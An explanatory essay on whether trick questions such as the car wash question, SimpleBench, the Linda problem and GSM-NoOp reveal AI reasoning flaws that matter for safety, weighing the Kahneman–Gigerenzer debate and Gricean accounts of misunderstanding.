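# Do Gotcha Questions Measure the Reasoning That Matters for AI Safety?

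## What a gotcha question is and what its failures are said to show

In the study of artificial intelligence, a gotcha question is one that most people find easy and that someone has written or selected because an AI model gets it wrong. The models are large language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the best-known example of 2026, a user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but many models recommended walking. People use failures like this one to support claims about how models think and whether anyone should trust them with important work. Psychologists have argued over the same kind of inference from human errors since the 1970s.

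### The car wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author tried it on four chatbots and got "walk" from all four. In February 2026 Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put it to 53 models, asking each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 11 chose "drive" on a single run. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right each time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three were wrong each time. Oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, scored ten out of ten, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 scored zero.

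Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", fewer than Wunderlich had expected. The share who saw the point is uncertain, because a person who clicks at random is right half the time. It would be 43% if everyone who missed the point clicked at random, and 71.5% if they all chose "walk". Either way, many people failed a question that is supposed to be trivial. Opper also has a commercial interest, since the article recommends supplying models with better context, which Opper's product does. But the company published the data from every run, so its interest is more reason to doubt the conclusions than the counts.

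The usual diagnosis is that the models followed a heuristic, a shortcut that gives a good answer in most cases but fails in predictable ones. Here the shortcut is to walk short distances. The 50 meters is the salient cue, the feature of the question that triggers the shortcut. The hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that determines the right answer, is that the car must be at the car wash.

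*The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports this diagnosis with an experiment that measured how much more likely each of seven models was to give "walk" than "drive" as its final answer. Six preferred walking under all six phrasings of the car wash question. Those six got 9 of 108 prompts right across that question and two like it, about filling a tank and replacing a flat tire. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward "drive". When the distance was lengthened instead, the six failing models switched to "drive" only at points between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. So the models gave the constraint some weight, but at short range the distance outweighed it.

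Results from later in the year are mixed. In May 2026, Christopher Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* tried a variant with a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. With extended reasoning ("thinking") switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, every GPT model except 5.4 passed. This roughly fits IBM scientist Chris Hay's claim, in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, that the failing models are typically small or have thinking turned off. But Horrocks also found that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models, including GPT-5.4, chose to take the car.

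By then the question was famous. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, told IBM that it no longer works as a challenge because "it's been learned". A model that saw the question and its answer in training can pass without working out anything about cars. A pass by a model from late 2026 is therefore weak evidence, but a failure would be stronger evidence than one in February.

### What separates a gotcha question from its neighbors

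Both models and most people fail hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, is the clearest case. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the exam's makers tested each question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. The makers of gotcha questions often select for model failure too, but nobody would call the exam's results embarrassing.

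An ambiguous question has more than one defensible reading, so an answer that seems wrong may be correct under another reading. Some people on social media consider the car wash question ambiguous, and one of them, quoted by IBM, called it a "stupid and unclear example".

The car wash question has not been tampered with, unlike what machine-learning researchers call an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a particular model. Typically, noise too faint for a person to notice is added to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier mistakes the panda for a gibbon. The question also differs from a prompt meant to elicit forbidden output, such as one that disguises a demand for weapon instructions as fiction. The failure in that case is complying, and a model can comply while fully understanding the request.

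Gotcha questions are made in two ways, and the method affects what a score means. Some authors start from a shortcut they expect models to take and write questions against it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) does this with scenarios that each have a goal, a salient cue and a hidden constraint that makes the obvious answer unworkable. Other authors keep a question because a model failed it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, largely this way. They generated requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the premise with numbers that prompt calculation. They then tested each request on a strong model. If the model failed, the request became a candidate for the final set. Otherwise, another model rewrote it to hide the trap better.

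The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap on 54.8% of the resulting 1,145 items, and eight of the twelve did so on fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues state that they designed the set to expose weaknesses rather than to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use, so the 54.8% score does not mean that Claude Opus 4.7 gets nearly half of ordinary requests wrong.

Questions that spread online have usually gone through both processes. Somebody has a hunch about a shortcut, tries a few questions, and posts one the chatbot got wrong, leaving out those it got right.

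### SimpleBench

The result on a single question can be a fluke, so it helps to ask many. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test covering space and time, social situations and trick wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%. The standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and pick the "most realistic" answer, which is much more help than Opper's bare question offered.

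The human score of 83.7% comes from nine participants. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company that copied the leaderboard in September, each participant answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question, so the evidence that people find any particular question easy is roughly one person's response. Even if all 225 answers were independent, sampling error alone would give the average a range of about 79% to 89%.

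When SimpleBench was new, its makers reported that people outperformed all 13 models they had tried. The best of those models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the models with 76.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro later led with 79.6%, until Claude Fable overtook it with 81.9% in June 2026, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter. In Tabbit's copy of the September 8, 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, both above the human figure, while GPT-6 Astra was just below it at 83.6%. The human sample had only nine people, so the fair reading is that they and the best models were level.

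By November 21, 2026, the makers had crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's heading, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", and the statement that people outperform every tested model. They kept their conclusion that memorized knowledge and approximate retrieval of reasoning are not always enough to answer basic questions. This is still true as a description of the scores, since Claude Fable 5.1 misses about one question in seven. But people score 83.7%, and nobody infers from this that they only retrieve memorized reasoning. The interpretation relied on a gap between people and models that has since closed.

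### Errors as evidence about the mind

The practice of inferring how people reason from their mistakes comes from psychology. From the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people short questions about probability and frequency, compared the answers with what logic or statistics requires, and used the pattern of errors to work out which heuristics people rely on. People may, for instance, judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the best-known question, the Linda problem, most people rank a conjunction of two statements about a woman as more probable than one of the statements alone. Their work became known as the heuristics-and-biases program. They thought the heuristics usually serve people well, and they valued the errors mainly as clues to how people reason. Critics replied that many of the errors came from the wording, from a reasonable misunderstanding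 of the question, or from how the experimenters chose their questions.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) apply the framework to language models in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They report that models show human-like biases, including sensitivity to framing and to the order of information, and they class these biases as fundamental failures rooted in training and architecture. They also report that research usually begins with simple tests that reveal a glaring failure, followed by larger evaluations that check how general it is. Arguments about AI safety often skip the larger evaluations and conclude from the simple test that the model is dangerous to rely on.

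### The argument from a wrong answer to a safety risk

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. The answer is wrong by the right standard.
2. It is wrong because of how the model reasons.
3. The same fault appears in real use often enough to matter.
4. Safety depends on the tasks where it appears.

If all four premises hold, the failure is evidence of a safety risk. The argument needs every one of them, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. Even if the argument fails, the model may be unsafe for other reasons.

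To judge an answer wrong, one must know what the question asked. Much of what a question conveys is implicature, Paul Grice's term for what a listener may infer beyond an utterance's literal content by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The blogger thinkingaides argues in *The Car Wash Test* that the car wash question requires only this kind of inference. On this view, since the user mentions no special circumstances, the listener should assume that the car is with the user and works. But cooperative speakers also seldom ask what they plainly know already, so a listener who takes the question as sincere may look for a reading in which walking could make sense.

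Before blaming a failure on the model's reasoning, one has to rule out other causes. The failure may be an artifact, meaning that it comes from the form of the test and not from a lack of the ability being tested. A forced choice could produce an artifact because it leaves the model no room to ask where the car is. Linguists draw a related distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 of Jo's trials with the bare question but passed 17 of 20 when the prompt made it write out the situation and its task before answering. It can therefore work out the answer but often does not do so unprompted, which could still worry someone who has to depend on it.

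Wunderlich extends the result to real use in one sentence, asking how models that fail here can handle "actual business logic". The 530 runs do not answer this fair question. The direct way to answer it would be representative sampling, which means picking test questions at random from the situations of interest, such as a month of a company's customer requests. Short of that, one can check a test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast an outcome outside the test, such as the rate of serious mistakes in handling those requests.

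Critics of trick questions often say that they lack ecological validity. The term commonly means how well a test represents real conditions, and by that standard the car wash question may have very little, because hardly anyone needs to ask it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, used it to mean how reliably a cue indicates the truth in an environment. In his sense, a short distance has high ecological validity as a sign that one should walk, because walking is the right choice for most 50-meter errands.

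Whether neglecting an unstated requirement threatens safety depends on where it happens. A user who gets bad advice about a car wash notices at once and loses a minute. But a system that schedules hospital transfers could endanger a patient if it overlooked the need for a ventilator in the receiving ward.

The same chain of reasoning can be used to argue that a model is safe because it gives the right answer, does so by reasoning well, and will reason as well in real use. Rising scores make this argument tempting. ARC Prize's *Results* page, for example, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

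A right answer is no more reliable than a wrong one as evidence of the reasoning behind it. Wunderlich reports that in the single run, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Li and colleagues tested for this kind of luck with paired questions, which are nearly identical but differ in one fact that reverses the right answer. In one version of each scenario the hidden constraint applied; in the other they removed it and kept the salient cue. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both perfect in Opper's ten runs, scored 28 and 13 percentage points lower when the constraint was removed. They often still gave the cautious answer when nothing called for it, which is like advising someone to drive 50 meters to a car wash just to pay a bill. Because this habit also produces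 the right answer to the original question, that question alone can't distinguish it from good reasoning.

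## Rewording the question: does an error that disappears count as an error?

Few people doubt that one should drive to the car wash, but psychologists disagreed about whether the usual answer to their best-known trick question, the Linda problem, was wrong. They also disagreed about what it meant that rewording the question eliminated most of the wrong answers.

### The Linda problem

Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. Participants then say whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, 85% of 142 people chose the second option.

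By the conjunction rule of probability theory, the second option can't be the more probable one. Every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist, so

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist),

and the last term is never negative. Tversky and Kahneman put the error down to a heuristic they named representativeness. People judge how well each option fits the description, and "feminist" improves the fit.

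The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, objected to the standard by which the answer counts as an error. For a frequentist, probability means how often something happens in a long series of cases, and a statement about one woman has no probability at all. On this view the conjunction rule applies to classes of people, so someone who picks the second option has not broken a law of probability. Gigerenzer granted that the choice violates the Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, but he denied that psychologists were entitled to impose that theory on participants when statisticians disagreed about it.

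The objection that people misunderstand "probable" is weaker than it looks, because many still make the error when the problem avoids that word. A bet that Linda is a bank teller pays out whenever a bet that she is a feminist bank teller does, so it is at least as good. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 60 people a hypothetical $10 bet of this kind, 56% still chose the conjunction. That is well below the 85% who did so with the original wording, so some of the original errors may have come from how people understood "probable" rather than how they reasoned about probability.

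Gigerenzer also argued from experiments. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler told people that 100 persons fit Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. Only 22% of 44 people gave the larger number to the conjunction, compared with 91% of 44 who had ranked the statements by probability. In a second, smaller experiment that varied the population size, the rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gigerenzer concluded that the untrained mind works like a frequentist statistician. He made the same case about overconfidence, where the later dispute depended on how researchers had picked their questions.

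The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if choosing the conjunction was never an error, the frequency version had no error to remove. The experiments establish only that people mostly take into account that one group contains another when the question is about groups, but mostly overlook it when the question describes a person.

### The mammography problem

With medical tests the standard is harder to dispute. Suppose that 1% of the women in a screening program have breast cancer, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that it also gives a positive result for 10% of the women without cancer. A woman tests positive. The chance that she has cancer is

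(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8%.

Many people give a far higher figure, because they neglect the base rate, meaning how common the disease is to begin with.

Here are the same facts as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 108 women test positive, and 9 of them, or one in 12, have cancer. Gigerenzer calls such counts natural frequencies. They save work because the 9 and the 99 already reflect the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to multiply by it. Saying "1% of women" instead of "a probability of 0.01" doesn't help, because the reader still has to do that multiplication.

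In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that people solved about one in six problems of this kind with probabilities and about one in two with natural frequencies. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had earlier found a larger gain, using a question first given to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. It described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Only 18% of the Harvard group gave the expected answer of 2%, and almost half said 95%. Among Stanford students, 12% answered correctly with the same wording and 76% with frequencies. When students also marked the cases on a grid of 100 squares, 23 out of 25 were right. The frequency version also supplied two facts that the original left out, that the test never misses a case and that the sample was random. According to Gigerenzer, further versions showed that these facts accounted for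 only a small part of the gain.

Other papers suggest the benefit is more limited. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that natural frequencies still require some mental arithmetic. A 2018 paper, cited in Araya's *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), starts from the finding that only 24% of people solve such problems even when they are stated in natural frequencies. It reports that many people with a mathematical education convert the counts back into probabilities.

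Gigerenzer questioned the standard here too. Patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so the base rate for the whole population may not apply to them, and the Harvard question didn't say why the patient was tested. He showed that how a case is selected matters, using a problem in which people guess from a short description whether a man is an engineer or a lawyer. In the original experiment, participants largely ignored the proportion of engineers and lawyers in the sample. When Gigerenzer's participants drew the descriptions from an urn themselves and could see that the draw was random, their answers moved toward the Bayesian ones.

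That defense doesn't apply to mammography, because screening programs invite women who have no symptoms. A woman who takes a positive result to mean a 90% chance of cancer is still badly mistaken, even though seeing the statistics as natural frequencies would have helped her.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They had already found in their 1983 study that asking for frequencies reduces the error. In that study, they asked participants about a health survey of adult men. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did, and this fell to 11% when they also changed the order of the questions. They concluded that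 some ways of presenting the question make it obvious that one group lies inside another, and that people use this hint when they get it.

If rewording the question removes the error by giving people a hint, taking the hint away should bring the error back. When separate groups each judged only one of the items, the group judging the conjunction again gave the higher estimate. One example with frequencies asked how many seven-letter words in a few pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily, and people gave them the higher estimate.

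They compared errors that disappear when a question is reworded with visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has them pointing inward. Inside a rectangular frame, the lines look equal because the frame gives the eye another way to compare their lengths. The illusion is still real without the frame, and still useful for studying vision.

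Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never claimed frequencies always produce good judgment, and that his group had published models of when they fail. He thought the useful question was why an illusion disappears, and that Kahneman and Tversky could not answer it because their heuristics could explain opposite results. They attributed neglect of the base rate to representativeness, but if people had given it too much weight, they could have attributed that to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. He wrote that saying frequencies work because they make the answer transparent is like the doctor in Molière explaining that opium causes sleep by its power to cause sleep.

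He also rejected the evidence from separate groups, because the conjunction fallacy is an inconsistency and a person who has judged only one item can't be inconsistent. That is logically right, but the answers can still be wrong. There can't be more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" in sixth place, so if the first group's average is higher, at least one of the averages is wrong. People also usually judge one item at a time in ordinary life. Someone who overestimates the chance of a detailed disaster will overspend on preparing for it, even if nobody asks them about a simpler one.

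His complaint about vague heuristics has held up better, and it applies to the study of AI. "The model followed the salient cue" fits almost any wrong answer after the fact. It becomes an explanation when it yields a prediction, as it did in the experiment that varied the distance to the car wash.

### Human biases in language models

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) recounts that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave these classic problems to the language model GPT-3 and found several human-like errors. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors common in earlier models had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Both findings concern systems that are now several generations old.

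In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared models from 2023 and 2024. Newer and larger models did much better on ten questions about beliefs, which mostly have a correct statistical answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. But on six questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble, newer and larger models were more likely to give the typical human answer. Claude 3 Opus gave it on four of them, and the older Claude 2 on one.

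The progress on belief questions is hard to interpret because textbooks print the famous ones with their solutions. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can matter by testing Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev answered the original version of a conjunction problem correctly in all 500 runs, but got an adapted version with the same structure wrong in all 500, with an average confidence above 94%.

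The follow-up is better evidence because we learn little more about other prompts from 500 runs of one prompt than from a single run. Across 30 new scenarios, Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, and on two of them, reversing the order of the options took it from never right to always right. Although rewording had removed the error in people, it exposed one in Jev, which would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the famous wording. Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove Jev had memorized the original.

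General-purpose models show a milder form of the same dependence. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems. The models averaged 96% accuracy on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised familiar problems in new wording.

Kraishan's results don't fit well with the idea that models make these errors because they have picked up human heuristics. The study gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in a plain version and in one with an irrelevant detail known to sway people. Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Of the other five biases, four leaned the opposite way in every model, though with five decisions per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Longer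 reasoning didn't reliably shrink any of the effects. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were already well behind the best models at the time, and newer ones differ widely from each other. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), one manipulation shifted the accuracy of both GPT-5.6 models by more than 40 percentage points and had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. A claim that "language models" have a given bias should therefore specify the model and the test.

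*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined whether the biases come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, or from finetuning, which teaches it to follow instructions. The study took two pretrained models with different biases and finetuned each on both models' instruction data. The biases came mainly from pretraining, though finetuning could shift them.

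Yechiam and Tarabeih propose in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) that models copy whatever behavior the text describes, even when that behavior is uninformative. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, and added that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 of the other. That preference reflects only the larger amount, but the models went on to favor the first currency themselves. They also became more averse to losses after reading a scientific abstract that reported strong loss aversion, even though the abstract described it as a bias. In the abstract experiment, however, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions.

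Models can also produce human errors on request. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models stood in for human participants on the Linda problem. Like the people, all six rated Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and four exaggerated the gap. A human-like answer may therefore be a good imitation of a person, and whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the user wanted.

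Prompts meant to reduce bias have had mixed results. Bini and colleagues got modest improvements by telling models to think as a rational investor. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing instructions on three older models. The instructions made the models much less likely to pick whichever option came first, but slightly worsened errors of judgment such as anchoring. Kraishan got better results with a specific instruction to restate every number in the question before answering. It reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, although five are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.057). When Araya posed a children's puzzle with the structure of the mammography problem, reasoning models worked in symbols. They used the helpful format, natural frequencies, only when the prompt suggested it, and then inconsistently.

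### Two studies of the car wash prompt

Jo's first study of the car wash question compared several additions to the prompt. STAR, a template from job-interview coaching, produced 17 right answers in 20. It has the model fill in a Situation, a Task, an Action and a Result. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Telling it about the user's car, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced only 6 right answers. The template and these facts together produced 19, and adding further background produced 20.

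The template contains no information about cars. Its effect seems to come from the Task line. In all 17 successes the model had written a task about the car, and in all 3 failures it had written one about the person. Once the model has written "get the car to the car wash", the rest of its answer tends to follow from that.

Jo came across the question while testing InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and at first took the result as support for the program's design. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested this with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by putting the same template inside InterviewMate's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it. By then, the prompt was more than 60 lines long. With the template alone, the model was right 100 times out of 100. With the template inside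 the system prompt, it was right 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 out of 20 for another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer first and reason afterward. One reply fits that description. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the template, stated that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But this reply came from a separate manual test. In the 20 runs that all failed, no reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so those runs don't show the model reasoning correctly but too late. Of the 6 right answers with the other profile, only 2 mentioned it. Jo didn't rerun the test without the suspect instructions, which would have been the obvious check. The production prompt also tells the model to speak as a job candidate and to use 30 to 60 words for most answers, and either instruction could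 have kept the model from using the template.

Jo also reports no run of Sonnet 4.6 without any system prompt, so we can't tell how much the template contributed to the perfect score. The model ran without extended thinking, and both studies used a single question. Still, a fall from 100% to 30% or less is far too big to be chance. Whatever the cause, the score with the template alone was almost useless for predicting how the model would do in the product.

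### What a fix proves if users do not reword

A rewording that removes a failure shows that the original wording contributed to it, but people who keep using the original wording still get the error. Suppose 90% of users phrase a request in a way that makes a model fail 80% of the time, and the other 10% use a phrasing that makes it fail 5% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%. Discovering the better phrasing doesn't lower that rate until more requests use it.

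Ordinary rewording doesn't seem to fix models' errors on the car wash question. It made no difference to the failing models in *The Model Says Walk*. Wu and colleagues show a chattier version that mentions the user's home and asks "Do you think I should drive or walk there?", and both Gemini and DeepSeek still recommended walking. A prompt that made the model state the goal did help, but few users would think to write one.

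People may not have to find the better wording themselves. A hospital can print natural frequencies in its leaflets, and patients benefit without knowing that another format exists. A company can likewise put a reasoning template in its system prompt. Rewording is a real fix if the organization controls the wording and the fix still works alongside the rest of the prompt. InterviewMate's template did not. If users write their own requests and these reach the model without an added template or rewording, the error rate that matters is the one for the users' own wording.

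Correcting the error inside the model would avoid this dependence on wording. Huang and colleagues tried this by adjusting the internal activations of two open models as they answered, which cut the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. Llama 3.3 kept its scores on other tests, but Qwen 2.5 lost up to 19 percentage points on them when the adjustment targeted errors of judgment.

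## How the question is understood: conversational rules and hidden ambiguity

Rewording a question may remove an error because it gives people a hint, as Kahneman and Tversky thought, or because the original wording led people to answer a different question from the one the experimenter intended. The second explanation is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, and some writers now use it to defend language models.

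### Grice's maxims

In the 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", Grice proposed that people normally cooperate in conversation by saying what its purpose requires at that point. He divided this cooperative principle into four maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. If a mother of three says "I have two children", her statement is literally true, but listeners will think she has exactly two. The maxim of quality is to say only what one believes and has evidence for, so a tourist who gets confident directions to the station can assume they are not a guess. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. In Grice's example, a passer-by tells a driver who is out of gas about a garage around the corner, which would be pointless if the passer-by thought it was closed. The maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. "She took the pills and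 fell ill" suggests that the pills came first, because orderly speakers describe events in sequence.

Listeners rely on these maxims even when a speaker ignores them, as the writers of test questions often do. In 1995 the psychologist Denis Hilton built on this point to propose a general account of reasoning errors, in which participants first work out what the experimenter means and then reason from that. They assume that the question is sincere and that every detail is there for a reason. An answer that looks wrong may therefore follow from an interpretation the experimenter didn't intend.

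Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, including Hilton, tested the idea in 1991 with a problem in which people judge whether a man is an engineer or a lawyer. Participants knew that 30% of the men were engineers. When they believed that psychologists had written the man's description, their average estimate of the chance that he was an engineer was 76%. When they believed that a computer had picked the same statements at random from a longer file, it was 40%. A psychologist, unlike a random process, presumably chooses details that matter. Much of the apparent neglect of the base rate therefore seems to have come from trust in whoever supplied the description.

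An added sentence can have a similar effect in a logic problem. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) describes an experiment that Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Participants read that a woman has an essay to write, and that if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. When asked what must follow, 96% concluded that she will study late. Another group also read that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, and only 38% of them concluded this. In standard logic, an extra premise can never cancel a valid inference, but this one made people wonder whether the library was open. When the extra sentence instead gave her a second reason to study, the figure stayed at 96%, so the drop was due to the content of the added sentence.

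### Did people misunderstand the Linda problem?

If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the conjunction rule settles the Linda problem and the description of Linda is irrelevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people expect the description to be relevant and therefore choose another meaning, such as "plausible". Dictionaries list such meanings, and "feminist bank teller" is a reasonable answer under them.

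To find out how people understood the problem, they asked 18 students in Munich to solve it and then explain it to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German word for "probability". Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. The group produced 39 paraphrases, only 7 of them mathematical, and 12 of those 15 students gave no mathematical paraphrase at all. The study was small, and the students explained the word only after they had answered. Someone who had followed the representativeness heuristic might also describe the task afterward as judging plausibility.

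The maxim of quantity may also lead people to misread "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for this by having one group rank a list containing the conjunction and another rank a list containing its parts. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reports that, among 86 participants, "feminist bank teller" had an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, with 1 as the most probable. When participants saw both options, and the plain one said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% still preferred the conjunction.

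Tversky and Kahneman also tested people who should have known what "probable" means. Of the doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, 85% broke the rule. In a medical version, doctors judged which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung would have. On average, 91% rated a likely and an unlikely symptom together as more probable than the unlikely one alone. Of 62 doctors asked how they had understood the single symptom, 60 said they had taken it to be one among others, so the result probably wasn't due to doctors reading it as the patient's only symptom.

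Later experiments dealt with both misreadings. Ashley Sides and colleagues (2002) let people bet real money on future events, which avoids the word "probable", and worded the statements so that one was plainly part of the other. The error was as common with bets as with ordinary questions about probability. Katya Tentori and colleagues (2004) asked participants which was most probable for a randomly chosen Scandinavian: blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair without blue eyes. Because the third option covers blond people without blue eyes, participants had little reason to read the first one that way. Many still chose the second, and about as many did when asked which group would be largest among 100 Scandinavians.

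In the 1983 results, the "whether or not" wording removed about a third of the errors, and so did the hypothetical bets. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the wrong answers to the Linda problem, but most people who get it wrong would still do so with clearer wording.

### Irrelevant clauses in math problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) used clauses added to math problems to argue that language models do not really reason. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The new names and numbers hardly affected the best models. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions.

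Mirzadeh and colleagues built a further test, GSM-NoOp, by adding a clause to maths problems that seems relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On the whole test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-mini's from 94.5% to 66.0%, and that of o1-preview, the best of the 25 models, from 92.7% to 77.4%. The researchers suggested that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

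A follower of Grice would reply that a cooperative speaker mentions small kiwis only if they matter, perhaps because they are too small to keep. This defense is weaker for another problem, in which Liam buys school supplies and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Even if the remark about inflation has a purpose, it can't mean that Liam should pay last year's prices now.

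Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight worked examples before each question. In one set, the examples were versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Several models did no better with them, although some weaker ones improved a lot. The conversational account can explain the lack of improvement, since a remark that appears only in the ninth version looks deliberate. It is harder to reconcile with the results from a second set, in which the examples contained irrelevant clauses and solutions that ignored them. After seeing eight irrelevant remarks from the same questioner, a person would stop expecting the ninth to matter. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples and Microsoft's Phi-3 did slightly worse, so misplaced trust in the questioner can't be the whole explanation for these small models.

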